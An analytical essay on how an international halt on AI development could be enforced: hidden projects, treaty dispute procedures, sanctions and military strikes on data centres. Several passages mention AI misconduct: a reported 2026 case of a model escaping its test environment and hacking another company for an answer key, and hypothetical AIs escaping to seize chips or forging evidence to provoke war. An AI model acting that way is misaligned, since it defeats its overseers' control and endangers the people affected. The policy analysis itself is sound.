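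The most direct argument over hidden projects began when a commenter proposed a stricter version of Plan S, in which the United States, China and their allies would destroy many of the existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. An *AI 2040* author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but saw a problem with hidden projects, because 100,000 hidden chips that would give their owner little strategic advantage in Plan A might give a great deal in a halted world.

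One scenario is set in 2040, when talks on restarting AI development are dragging on and a hidden project has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient since 2030. The project is a few years from fully automating AI research and would probably have superintelligence a few years after that. The scenario does not present the outcome as obvious.

The hidden project in this story has enough compute. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use for their timetable, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year, 3,000 times the limit for a legal run. The algorithmic progress is more doubtful. To become a hundred times more efficient in ten years, the group's algorithms would have to improve by a factor of about 1.6 each year. A tenfold gain would require a factor of about 1.3. The whole field has recently managed about 2.8, with thousands of researchers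 publishing their results. The hidden group would therefore have to double its efficiency between a fifth and nearly half as often as the whole field, on its own. Barnett's finding about small experiments makes this possible, but it would be a remarkable achievement for an isolated team.

The commenter was less afraid of hidden projects, reasoning that if the two powers were frightened enough to blow up their own chip-making machines, neither would want to build a secret AI, and nobody else could hide 100,000 chips. The commenter thought it over 70% likely that spies would uncover such a project, after which other states would very likely bomb it. Chips also seem to break down after about five years of use. Even a successful project would have to build robots, drones and more computers before it could dominate anyone, and others would easily notice this in a world without much advanced computing.

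The claim about motives is the weakest. Another participant replied that each government would still gain from having a slightly more powerful AI than the other, however dangerous both thought AI was. Governments that were more afraid would agree on a lower limit and then have the same reason to exceed it. The commenter answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. That is true, but inspections are meant to catch the countries that break it.

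The 70% figure is a guess, and it is too low for a halt. If three projects started over several decades and governments had a 70% chance of finding each, they would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding all of them. By the standard of the book's treaty, even one miss would be too many.

The claim that a successful project would soon become visible depends on what its AI does first. Factories and drone armies are easy to see, but an attack over computer networks might not be. Kokotajlo cites the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. A much more capable system might not need a factory until it was too late to stop.

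The commenter's point about what such an AI could seize after escaping is stronger. In Plan A, a hidden project could use its smarter AI to seize part of an enormous stock of chips, robots and drones. In a world that had dismantled its chip industry, there would be far less to seize. But only the strict version of Plan S has this advantage. Under MIRI's model agreement, owners retain their chips, which keep running today's models at monitored sites. If such a halt began in 2029 with the 200 million H100-equivalents in *AI 2040*, a hidden AI that escaped could try to take over some of them.

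The commenter's strongest argument may be that chips wear out. If the five-year figure is right, a project that started in 2030 would have to replace all its chips by 2035 and again by 2040, when new ones would be scarce or no longer made. *AI 2040*'s hidden project needed about 14 years, even with 500,000 H100-equivalents and ideas leaking from the open projects. If chips lasted five years, a smaller group in a halted world with no supply of new ones would almost certainly run out of hardware first, unless progress needed much less compute than *AI 2040* assumes.

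## States that refuse to join or break the rules: measures short of force

Once a government finds a forbidden cluster, its next step depends on where the cluster is and who runs it. The cluster may belong to a country that never joined the halt and so broke no promise, to a member state that broke several promises by hiding it, or to a company or group of researchers that may have deceived its own member government. MIRI's two drafts give governments different tools for each case, though writers on a halt often call all of them "rogue".

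### What members promise and what they gain

The drafters compare their opening article with Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which each nuclear-weapon state promises not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help or encourage other states to acquire them. That promise covers only the state's own conduct. Article I of both MIRI drafts requires a member to give up superintelligence, to stop everybody in its territory from working towards it, and to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against its development in countries that haven't joined.

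A member can meet this last duty by doing nothing, so no member has to join sanctions against a non-party. The drafts also don't define "reasonable" or specify whether a member that keeps trading with a sanctioned country is impeding the sanctions.

In return, members may keep their AI chips, under inspection, and buy more with a presumption of approval, without other states trying to seize or destroy them. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering "security" and access to AI infrastructure, but don't say what kind of security. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state, even reluctant ones.

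The drafts treat small states differently. Under the treaty from If Anyone Builds It, every member pays a share of the budget, on a scale based on the UN's. Each member also votes in a yearly conference and can run for one of the ten elected seats on the Executive Council. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, only Council members pay, but the other members have no vote. They can propose amendments, which the Council can ignore. Both drafts require members to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year on their territory and to monitor research close to what is banned.

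A country with no chip factories and few data centres has little reason to join. From outside, it can avoid inspections, rent computing time in a member state and use the same chatbots as everyone else. The drafters mention that members could cut non-parties off from rented chips and online AI models, but neither draft includes such a ban. A ban would make membership more valuable, but it would also give excluded governments a reason to acquire their own chips.

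### A country outside the agreement with a few chips

The main measure against states that refuse to join is refusing to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. It should work on most countries once their existing chips wear out.

Even a few chips can be dangerous. The drafters calculate that a university with 1,000 H100s bought before the halt could complete a forbidden training run in 12 days. Refusing to sell it more chips would not affect that run or stop research on better algorithms, much of which needs only a few chips. Members promise not to publish banned research, but a laboratory in a non-party state could post its results online.

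Under Article XII of both drafts, if the country carries on, members should normally try other measures before they use force: trade restrictions or economic sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Neither draft specifies how long members should wait for these to work, and members can skip them in an emergency.

Non-parties also get less chance than members to explain themselves. The formal dispute process covers only complaints by one member about another, so non-parties have no right to a hearing. The Executive Council can ask a non-party for information, but the non-party has not agreed to answer or to admit inspectors. Other governments would therefore know less about non-parties than about members.

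The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more hopeful. According to its section *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, no government would refuse if it understood the threat, because its leaders don't want to die either. The section cites North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them. This is a poor example because North Korea did build its bombs, and the premise of a halt is that building superintelligence is what kills everyone.

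The supplement also concedes that some government might gamble if it thought AI had a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments sign. But leaders persuaded by that argument would believe in odds close to those at which the supplement says some might defect. Fear alone would stop governments from defecting only if they thought disaster was nearly certain, and persuading them of that would be much harder.

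The supplement relies on pressure to deter leaders who remain unconvinced. It argues that if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all said they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, even a leader who disagreed probably wouldn't risk it. That seems right for a small country facing all six, but it offers little guidance on what would happen if one of the six were the suspect.

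### A member that cheats

Both drafts use almost the same dispute process, Article XI, adapted from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member that suspects another of a breach notifies that state, the director-general and the Executive Council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and the drafters think even five may be too long.

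If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, it can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Inspectors need the accused state's approval, so the officials who run the agreement keep lists of inspectors acceptable to each side.

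If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or tell the state to give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend protective action, the drafts' term for steps up to the use of force, but it has no means of compelling any state to comply. The drafts don't specify which sanctions members should impose, and they don't say that a state in breach loses the presumption that it may buy more chips.

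Members could also raise complaints about mistreated whistleblowers or an unjustified use of protective action in the same way.

The two drafts differ most in who makes these decisions.

| Decision | If Anyone Builds It treaty | Scher and colleagues' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Order a challenge inspection | Majority of the 15-member Council | The United States and China must agree |
| Find that a member broke the rules | Majority vote | The United States and China must agree |
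| Call for sanctions | Majority vote | The United States and China must agree |
| Take protective action | Any member, with review by the Council afterwards | Any member, with review by the Council afterwards |

In the book's treaty, a quorum is ten Council members, so as few as six governments could find that another has broken it. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council has a veto. Neither draft stops a Council member from voting on its own case.

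The standards of evidence are loose. The Council can order an inspection on "credible information", and a single member can take protective action on "credible evidence". The drafters define neither phrase and set no standard for finding a violation. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, the technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China, but not to the other members. A third country deciding whether to join in sanctions might have to rely on what those two governments told it.

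The process takes a week: five days for an explanation, one for the Council to seek consensus before it votes, and one to open the site. That is fast for diplomacy but slow for AI, since the drafters calculate that a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish five forbidden training runs in that time. An accuser with good evidence can save most of the week by requesting an inspection without first asking for an explanation, which would also deny a cheating state five days to hide the evidence.

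The drafters hope the deadlines are short enough for members to wait for a ruling before taking protective action. But Article XII doesn't list the dispute process among the steps for members to try first. A government could impose sanctions, decide that they had failed and then act, without asking the Council.

### A group inside a member state

Under both drafts, each government must stop anyone in its territory from doing forbidden training and research, and pass new laws where necessary. Such laws have good precedents. The United States passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and Congress amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

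The drafters also considered groups that spread their work across borders, such as a company in one country that hires somebody in a second to operate chips in a third. To stop governments from blaming each other, the research rules ban each kind of help separately, so each of the three governments would be responsible for the part done in its territory. In a footnote, the drafters suggest that governments might extend the definition of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

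This is the easiest of the three cases if the government wants to help. Its police can search a suspected building and seize equipment without the Council's approval, which foreign inspectors need for a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues mention that a government could also ask for outside help in finding clusters.

The case is harder if the host government is weak, corrupt or slow. The government has promised to "prohibit and prevent" the activity, so other members could bring a complaint against it even if it knew nothing about the group. They could also act against the group directly, since protective action can target a "State or other actor". Neither draft requires them to ask the host government first or give its police time to act. A short deadline for the host to deal with the group would fill this gap.

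### Plan A's missing procedure

The critic of Plan A who raised the worry about surveillance also makes the strongest objection to this part of enforcement. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic says that the plan describes in detail how the United States and China would watch each other's computing and how each could destroy the other's, but almost no measures between those two. Under the plan, companies answer to regulators in their own countries, but no procedure binds the two governments when their regulators disagree.

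The critic takes an example from the scenario itself, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI learn new skills while in use. Chinese regulators think it is fine. American regulators want to ban it because they judge a model's safety by testing it before release, and this model would keep changing afterward. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, countries in the scenario ban a practice once most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

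The critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and argues that the point of an agreement is to settle disputes by something other than raw power. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for example, is meant to produce different results from those the stronger country could impose. Two governments about to make their economies vulnerable to each other would want to know how they would settle an argument before either destroyed anything.

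In the scenario, the international body also makes wise decisions, such as keeping publicly released AIs bad at AI research. The critic sees no reason to expect this from a body run by whoever has the most bargaining power.

One of the authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and thought it had made the best choice, and invited the critic to propose something better. The author wrote that even without more structure, research transparency and the threat of mutual destruction would be a significant improvement on the present, though countries would otherwise have to "muddle through" case by case.

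The critic answered that the lack of structure would make governments less likely to sign, because they would be accepting a concrete danger, that a rival could cripple their economy at any time, to avoid a diffuse and uncertain one.

The critic's argument is stronger. The author may be right that muddling through is better with good information than without it, and in the continual-learning story both sides at least know what the Chinese company has found. But under Plan A, governments deliberately give each other the power to destroy their data centres, which they haven't done today. The plan therefore has to be better than the present by enough to make up for that danger. The author also doesn't explain what happens if Xi refuses.

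### Does MIRI's agreement escape the objection?

MIRI's agreement has the steps and deadlines that Plan A lacks, and it handles some disputes better because a halt has a default. If the Chinese company wanted to use continual learning in a training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, its method would have to be on the list of approved techniques. The American inspector could also refuse to sign. If the two governments disagreed, the method would stay banned without either having to threaten the other.

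The same consensus rule that makes the limits hard to relax also makes them hard to enforce against either of the two countries that wrote them. When a government suspects cheating, the two-member Council can order an inspection or find a violation only if both members agree.

Suppose American intelligence suspects that a Chinese military site is training a forbidden model. China acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours, and within five days it says that the site does weather forecasting. The United States requests a challenge inspection, and China votes against it. The United States can impose its own sanctions or appeal to the Security Council, where China has a veto. After that, it can only give up or claim that it has credible evidence and take protective action. China would have the same options if it suspected an American site. Scher and colleagues expect each power to run its own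 verification effort, which would make the accuser better informed but wouldn't settle the dispute.

The agreement therefore resolves the objection for every country except the United States and China, the two that most worried Plan A's critic. If the suspected site were in Brazil, for example, the United States and China could together order an inspection and demand that Brazil give up the chips.

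Changing the voting rule would not be easy, because in a council of two, barring the accused from voting would let the accuser decide alone. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the Council, but each new member would also get a veto, making it even harder for the Council to act.

The If Anyone Builds It treaty is stronger on paper, because eight of the 15 Council members could order an inspection of the Chinese site even if China objected. China might still refuse to let inspectors in, but it would be defying a ruling it had promised to accept, which would give other countries a clearer reason to join in sanctions.

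Getting the two powers to agree to this would be difficult. The critic thinks any procedure acceptable to the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and doubts that either would let other countries cast the deciding vote. The book's drafters admit that governments may not want to give an international body so much authority. MIRI has two drafts, and the two powers are less likely to sign the only one that could settle a dispute between them.

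### What sanctions did in North Korea and Iran

The drafters cite North Korea and Iran as precedents for pressure on states that break or leave arms agreements, and neither is very encouraging.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then hid some of its plutonium production. The International Atomic Energy Agency called for a special inspection after other governments supplied intelligence. North Korea refused, later left the treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions under Resolution 1718, but North Korea has tested five more bombs since. The drafters cite the sanctions as a precedent for acting against a country that has withdrawn, though they acknowledge that these did not stop the programme.

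Both drafts try to make such an exit harder by requiring 12 months' notice. During that time, the departing state must place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under outside control or make them permanently unusable. This would work on a government that gave notice and complied until it left, but one leaving to build superintelligence would be more likely to keep the chips and skip the notice.

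Sanctions on Iran achieved more. The Security Council first imposed them in 2006 and later expanded them. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for an end to most of the sanctions. But the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran then went past the limits. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

Sanctions helped bring Iran to an agreement because it could expect relief if it complied, and the agreement collapsed after the relief ended. MIRI's drafts specify when protective action must stop, for instance once inspectors confirm that the forbidden work has ended. They don't specify when sanctions would end, and that omission would give a sanctioned country less reason to comply.

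Nine years passed between the first sanctions and the deal. Pressure that slow might still work against the hidden project in *AI 2040*, which needs about 14 years to reach superintelligence. It would come too late if a much smaller project could get there in a few years, as people who favour a 16-chip limit fear.

Chips do give governments one advantage they lacked with North Korea and Iran. Both countries could produce their own nuclear material, but almost no country can make its own advanced AI chips. If members refused to sell chips to a country that can't make them, the sanction would have more effect as that country's old chips wore out. China, which has its own chip industry, is the main exception.

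## Military strikes on a rogue state's data centres

Sanctions can take years to work, and a determined government may endure them. MIRI's proposals for a halt therefore allow other states, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb the chips of a state that keeps building forbidden AI. Yudkowsky proposed this in a few lines in 2023, and MIRI's researchers have since expanded it into a nine-paragraph treaty article.

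### From a magazine essay to Article XII

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME in March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if intelligence agencies found a country outside the agreement building a large cluster of chips. He argued that they should fear "a shooting conflict between nations" less than a breach of the moratorium, and that nuclear-armed allies should be openly "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that made large training runs less likely.

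Many readers took this as a call for war. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his plan was likely to cause. A commenter on a repost of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought the proposal went well beyond an enforceable treaty, because it would allow attacks on countries that had never signed.

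Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons. He wanted allied countries to destroy a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear ones. He accepted that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, called his proposal extraordinary, and did not expect governments to adopt it.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), written after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He complained that opponents had invented quotations in which he called for bombing or nuking data centres. Futurism, a news site, had quoted the airstrike line correctly, though the web address of its article contained the words "bomb datacenters". Yudkowsky said he had meant a strike by governments to protect a ban that was already working. He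 argued that a lone attacker would achieve nothing, because other companies would buy the same chips and carry on.

The complaint about nuclear weapons had slightly more basis. Commenters under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* noted that he had once described a future treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons. They also quoted his retraction, in which he apologised and said he had been picturing an end state, not recommending a policy.

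Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the proposal in milder words in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want governments to make the threat plain in advance, so that a miscalculation doesn't force anyone to carry it out. If a state presses ahead anyway, they accept limited military action, "or even war" if that state chooses to escalate.

The body of Scher and colleagues' report is more guarded, saying that countries may "disrupt, slow, or impede" forbidden development if diplomacy and sanctions fail. But their agreement's Article XII is almost identical to the one in the If Anyone Builds It treaty, and both list military action among the permitted measures. The drafters acknowledge that similar agreements often leave force implicit, but they mention it explicitly because they think the halt depends on deterrence and because a written rule can also limit its use.

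### Who may strike, on what proof and after what warning

| Text | Who may strike | Proof | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME essay | Allied countries | Intelligence that a cluster is under construction | A policy announced in advance |
| Book's online supplement | States that have signed | Not specified | A threat made plain in advance |
| Both treaty drafts | Any member, acting alone | "Credible evidence" of forbidden work, under way or imminent | Softer measures first, except in emergencies |

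Under Article XII, a member may use cyberattacks, seize chips, disable a site or bomb it. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical". The member may not annex territory or try to change the regime. It must publicly state its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it must stop once inspectors certify that the forbidden work has ended.

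However, the attacker can publish the statement after the strike, since it is due only when the action begins "or as soon as security permits". Neither draft requires an ultimatum to the state concerned. This is strange, because the defenders' main argument is that a government can see the threat coming and avoid it. In Yudkowsky's own example, diplomats first tell North Korea to shut down its data centre. One added sentence could require such a warning, even with a deadline of only a day.

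The exception for emergencies would also cover most of the sites that governments discovered. They are most likely to find clusters of 1,000 H100s or more, which could finish a forbidden run within two weeks, before sanctions had any effect. Sanctions could have months to take effect against a cluster of 100 chips, but few governments would bomb a cluster that small.

By 2025, developers had already trained dozens of models past the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit without any deaths, so a single forbidden run is not an emergency in the ordinary sense. The drafts presume that any unauthorised run above the limits aims at superintelligence, so a university in a non-party state that trained a model slightly over the limit would meet the legal description of a target. Its only protection would be the words "necessary and proportionate". A second, much higher limit for military action would fix this.

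### Does every law rest on force?

The case for strikes has three parts. Every law is backed by force, and a law against superintelligence would be too. If governments make the threat clear enough, they will rarely have to carry it out. If they do, a limited war is better than human extinction.

Yudkowsky introduces the first claim with a quotation from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, who described how refusing to pay taxes can lead to fines, then jail, and finally being shot. Yudkowsky adds that lawful force is predictable and avoidable and comes from a few known sources, so people can learn the rules and stay safe. He wants a ban on superintelligence to work the same way.

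Most treaties don't rely on military force. Governments usually comply because other countries might otherwise stop complying or impose sanctions. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. But threatening to stop complying is useless in a halt on AI development, because answering one forbidden project with more of them would make nobody safer. Defenders of strikes can therefore fairly argue that a halt needs a stronger sanction than most treaties do.

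Article XII fits Yudkowsky's description of lawful force badly. If nearly every country joined, nearly 200 governments could each decide that the evidence was credible and attack. Force could then come from many sources, and the target would have to guess how each government would interpret the evidence. A rule that only the Executive Council could authorise a strike would come much closer to his idea.

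### Would a clear threat be enough?

Yudkowsky cites two wars to support the second claim. On one historical view, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he read Britain's polite warnings himself and took them for weakness. Saddam Hussein is thought to have similarly misread diplomatic signals before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. In his 2023 clarification, Yudkowsky argued that governments afraid of AI should state exactly what they would attack, even if their fear were mistaken, because the other side would still need to know.

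A commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* disputed the first example. According to the commenter, Hitler's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, had convinced himself and Hitler that Britain was bluffing, and the German embassy in London sent Hitler translated articles from newspapers that favoured appeasement. If the commenter is right, Hitler understood the threat but didn't believe it, and plainer words might not have deterred him.

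With AI too, the likelier problem is that a rogue state won't believe the threat of a strike. A leader who thinks superintelligence would be safe may find it hard to believe that other governments would go to war over a building full of computers, especially if they had never done it before. The threat would be more believable once they had carried out a strike.

One critic of the TIME essay imagined a foreign nuclear power giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face airstrikes on its data centres. The critic put the chance that the Americans would comply below 1%, because they would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite further demands. The critic thought they would probably hide their data centres and speed up their research.

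The comparison is not quite fair to a halt, because under a treaty the countries making the threat would have given up the same technology, and the target could join them on the same terms. That would make it easier for the target to back down. But a government that saw the treaty as its rivals' project would probably react much as the critic expects.

Iran is a similar case. It built its enrichment plant at Fordow inside a mountain, where it would be hard to bomb, and years of Israeli and American threats did not make it give up enrichment.

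### What if extinction is only probable?

If superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, and a strike were the only way to stop it, almost any war would be the lesser evil. Most people who worry about AI are less certain. One reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* put the risk at about 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky's proposals would be "deranged" at that level but right at 50% or more. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, which would justify decades of safety research.

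Neither was weighing a particular strike. The benefit of bombing a data centre depends on whether it would have produced superintelligence and whether the bombs would prevent that. If a site had a 5% chance of succeeding when left alone, and a strike had a 50% chance of stopping it for good, the strike would have a 2.5% chance of preventing superintelligence there, and it might start a war that killed a billion people. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show how much the case for a strike depends on its premises.

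| Chance that superintelligence would kill everyone | Expected lives saved by the strike | Highest chance of such a war worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 million | 0.2% |
| 10% | 20 million | 2% |
| 50% | 100 million | 10% |
| 100% | 200 million | 20% |

Scher and colleagues use a 10% risk of extinction to justify a halt. At that level of risk, the strike is worth it only if the chance of a catastrophic war is below 2%. The chance might be that low if the target is a small country without allies, but this is much harder to believe if the target has nuclear weapons. So a 10% risk may justify stopping AI development by agreement but not bombing a country that refuses.

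The result also depends on values. Someone who counts all the people who would never be born after an extinction would accept a far greater risk of war. Some readers of the essay thought advanced AI would defeat ageing, so in their view destroying a project that might have been safe would also lead to deaths that the AI might have prevented.

The table compares a strike with doing nothing, but governments would have other choices. The critic who imagined the ultimatum to the United States argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war could also spend trillions on safety research, cut a defiant country off from the internet and stop its supply of chips. Each of these would reduce the danger that the strike is meant to remove. These measures would help least when time is short, so the case for bombing depends heavily on how close the project is to success.

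### A target with nuclear weapons

Yudkowsky supposes that North Korea, with around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. The United States and China threaten to destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down, and they strike if it refuses. He doubts that North Korea would reply with nuclear weapons, because that would end badly for its leaders, but he thinks the world should accept the risk.

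Recent events give him some support, because they show that a limited strike on a nuclear power does not automatically start a nuclear war. In May 2025 India bombed targets in Pakistan, and the fighting between the two nuclear powers ended after four days without nuclear use. A few weeks later Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia answered with conventional attacks.

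Neither attacker, however, was trying to make its enemy give up a programme permanently. North Korea's leaders might also take a strike on a prized project as the start of an attempt to remove them. In 1994, when North Korea had at most a bomb or two, the United States considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon but negotiated instead, partly because it feared a war that would devastate South Korea.

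If the allies exempted nuclear powers, they would be threatening only countries that are easy to bomb and unlikely to lead in AI. Without an exemption, each strike on a nuclear power would rely on that country's restraint in responding. Yudkowsky's position is at least consistent, since on his premise a project in a nuclear-armed state would be just as deadly.

### Striking the wrong building

Satellites can show a large building with cooling equipment and a heavy power supply, but not what its computers are doing. The drafts would make a breach easier to prove because they forbid any undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, whatever it computes, though attackers would still have to know that the chips were there.

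Even very accurate intelligence leads to many false accusations when real violations are rare. If agencies examined 1,000 suspicious sites, five of which were forbidden projects, and judged each site correctly 99% of the time, they would identify all or nearly all of the five. They would also accuse about ten innocent owners, so about two out of three accusations would be wrong.

Inspections are the best way to avoid striking an innocent government. A government could clear itself by letting inspectors in, and a refusal would be evidence against it. That works for members of the agreement, but non-parties don't have to admit inspectors, and some would refuse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as military secrets at the same site.

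One precedent the draft cites is Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which followed Iraq's failure to cooperate with UN inspectors and aimed to reduce its ability to make weapons of mass destruction. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpiles in 1991 and had not revived its nuclear programme. This makes it a worrying precedent, because Iraq's obstruction of the inspectors had looked like proof of weapons that it mostly no longer had.

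The critic of the TIME essay added that a hostile AI could try to start a war by inventing evidence of a hidden cluster in Russia and waiting for the allies to demand that Russia dismantle it. Forging documents and messages would be easy for the kind of system the halt is meant to prevent.

### The UN Charter

The drafters base Article XII on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. They argue that the scale and speed of the threat may require states to act before superintelligence exists. But Article 51 recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and the Charter otherwise forbids states from using force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it.

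Some lawyers accept the use of force to stop an attack that is about to happen. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Under it, the need for self-defence must be so urgent that it leaves no other choice and no time to deliberate. A strike on a data centre that might contribute to a dangerous AI in a few years would not meet this test, and training a model is not an armed attack in any usual sense.

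States can't make such strikes legal by signing a treaty among themselves, because a treaty doesn't bind countries that haven't joined it and the UN Charter takes precedence over other agreements. A member might be said to have consented to strikes on its own territory by accepting Article XII, though lawyers would dispute that too. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that permits force against an outsider that has not attacked first. The reader noted that governments never signed one to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, although many experts expected far more countries to get them.

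Yudkowsky had cited Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent. The same reader replied that the attack was unlawful, though they agreed with Israel's decision to carry it out. The Security Council, including the United States, had condemned it unanimously.

The Council could make strikes lawful by declaring forbidden AI development a threat to peace and authorising force against it. The drafters mention this power but treat an appeal to the Council as one of the steps to try before a member acts alone. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto a resolution. If all five supported a halt, the Council could probably authorise strikes in advance. Without that authorisation, any country that launched a strike would be asking others to accept a breach of the rule that protects them from invasion.

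### Strikes as a pretext

The critic of the TIME essay gave the example of Uganda building an AI to find a cure for a disease that afflicts its people. In this example, other countries order Uganda to stop, under a treaty it never signed, and then bomb it. Under the draft treaties, Uganda would risk a strike if the model needed more training than the limits allow. If it joined, it could ask for a medical exemption.

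Article XII forbids members to use a strike as a cover for conquest or wider military aims, but the Executive Council checks compliance only after the strike. Under the book's treaty, the Council could then call for sanctions on the attacker. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Members also promise not to punish "measured" strikes by others, a term left undefined.

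Checking first would cause little delay, since the Council in the book's treaty can already decide in about a day. The drafters could require its approval before any strike, except perhaps against a run that was hours from completion. They prefer to leave the decision with each government. They are right that no treaty can stop a country from defending itself, but the treaty doesn't have to approve the strike.

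### What past strikes achieved

The drafters cite Iran and Iraq as evidence that countries will use force against dangerous technology, but do not examine whether the force worked. The most studied case is Israel's attack on Osirak, a reactor France was building near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, before it began operating. Yudkowsky thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait.

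The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and that it started a secret one because of the attack. Losing the reactor forced Iraq to take a harder technical route, but a decade later it was close to being able to build a bomb. Dan Reiter, another political scientist, had argued in 2005 that the reactor was a poor source of bomb material in any case. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed did far more than the bombing to end the programme.

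Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 went better. It destroyed a building in the eastern desert that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. Syria did not strike back, and there is no public evidence that it tried to rebuild it. American officials said Syria had relied on help from North Korea, so it could not easily replace what it lost. Israel kept quiet about the attack for more than ten years, which let Syria's president avoid a public humiliation that might have forced him to retaliate. Under Article XII, by contrast, the attacker would have to announce what it had done and why.

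In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and American bombers joined in nine days later. An early American intelligence assessment obtained by reporters estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years. In his talk that August, Scher cited the strikes as a precedent and said that nobody yet knew how effective they had been.

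Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a truce followed. Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a much larger war. The first round of strikes had damaged the nuclear programme but left outsiders knowing much less about what remained. A similar loss of information would badly weaken a halt to AI development, which depends on inspectors more than on bombers.

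### What bombs would do to a data centre

A large data centre is in some ways an easier target than a nuclear programme. It stands above ground, needs an enormous power supply and is full of equipment that few countries can make. If export controls were working, a state without its own chip industry might need many years to replace 10,000 lost chips. It would be in the position of Syria, which could not replace what others had supplied, rather than that of Iraq.

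A strike on a data centre can't destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. The weights of a large model fit on a portable drive, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A strike therefore has to come before training ends, or the attackers will have started a conflict and left the model intact. The owner's researchers would also keep what they had learned, as Iraq's did. After a first strike, other governments would have a reason to bury their chips or spread them over many small sites, which inspectors expect to struggle to find.

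The 2026 war with Iran was the first real test of attacks on large commercial data centres. In March, Amazon reported that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires did further harm. Banks and other Amazon cloud customers in the region lost services.

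The attackers were not trying to stop anybody from training AI, so the episode is weak evidence of whether a strike could end a project. But it does show that small drones can put a modern data centre out of action, and that ordinary people soon notice. The effect on ordinary people could be worse under a halt, because MIRI's draft would gather chips from many owners into a few large sites. A government that broke the rules at one of these sites could be running its hospitals' software in the same building, which would make the attacker's promise to spare essential services hard to keep.

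### A strike that nobody narrates

None of MIRI's texts describes a strike from first suspicion to aftermath. A treaty can't be expected to do that, and Yudkowsky's essays are about what governments should be willing to do. *AI 2040* describes threats between the United States and China in much more detail than any attack on a smaller country.

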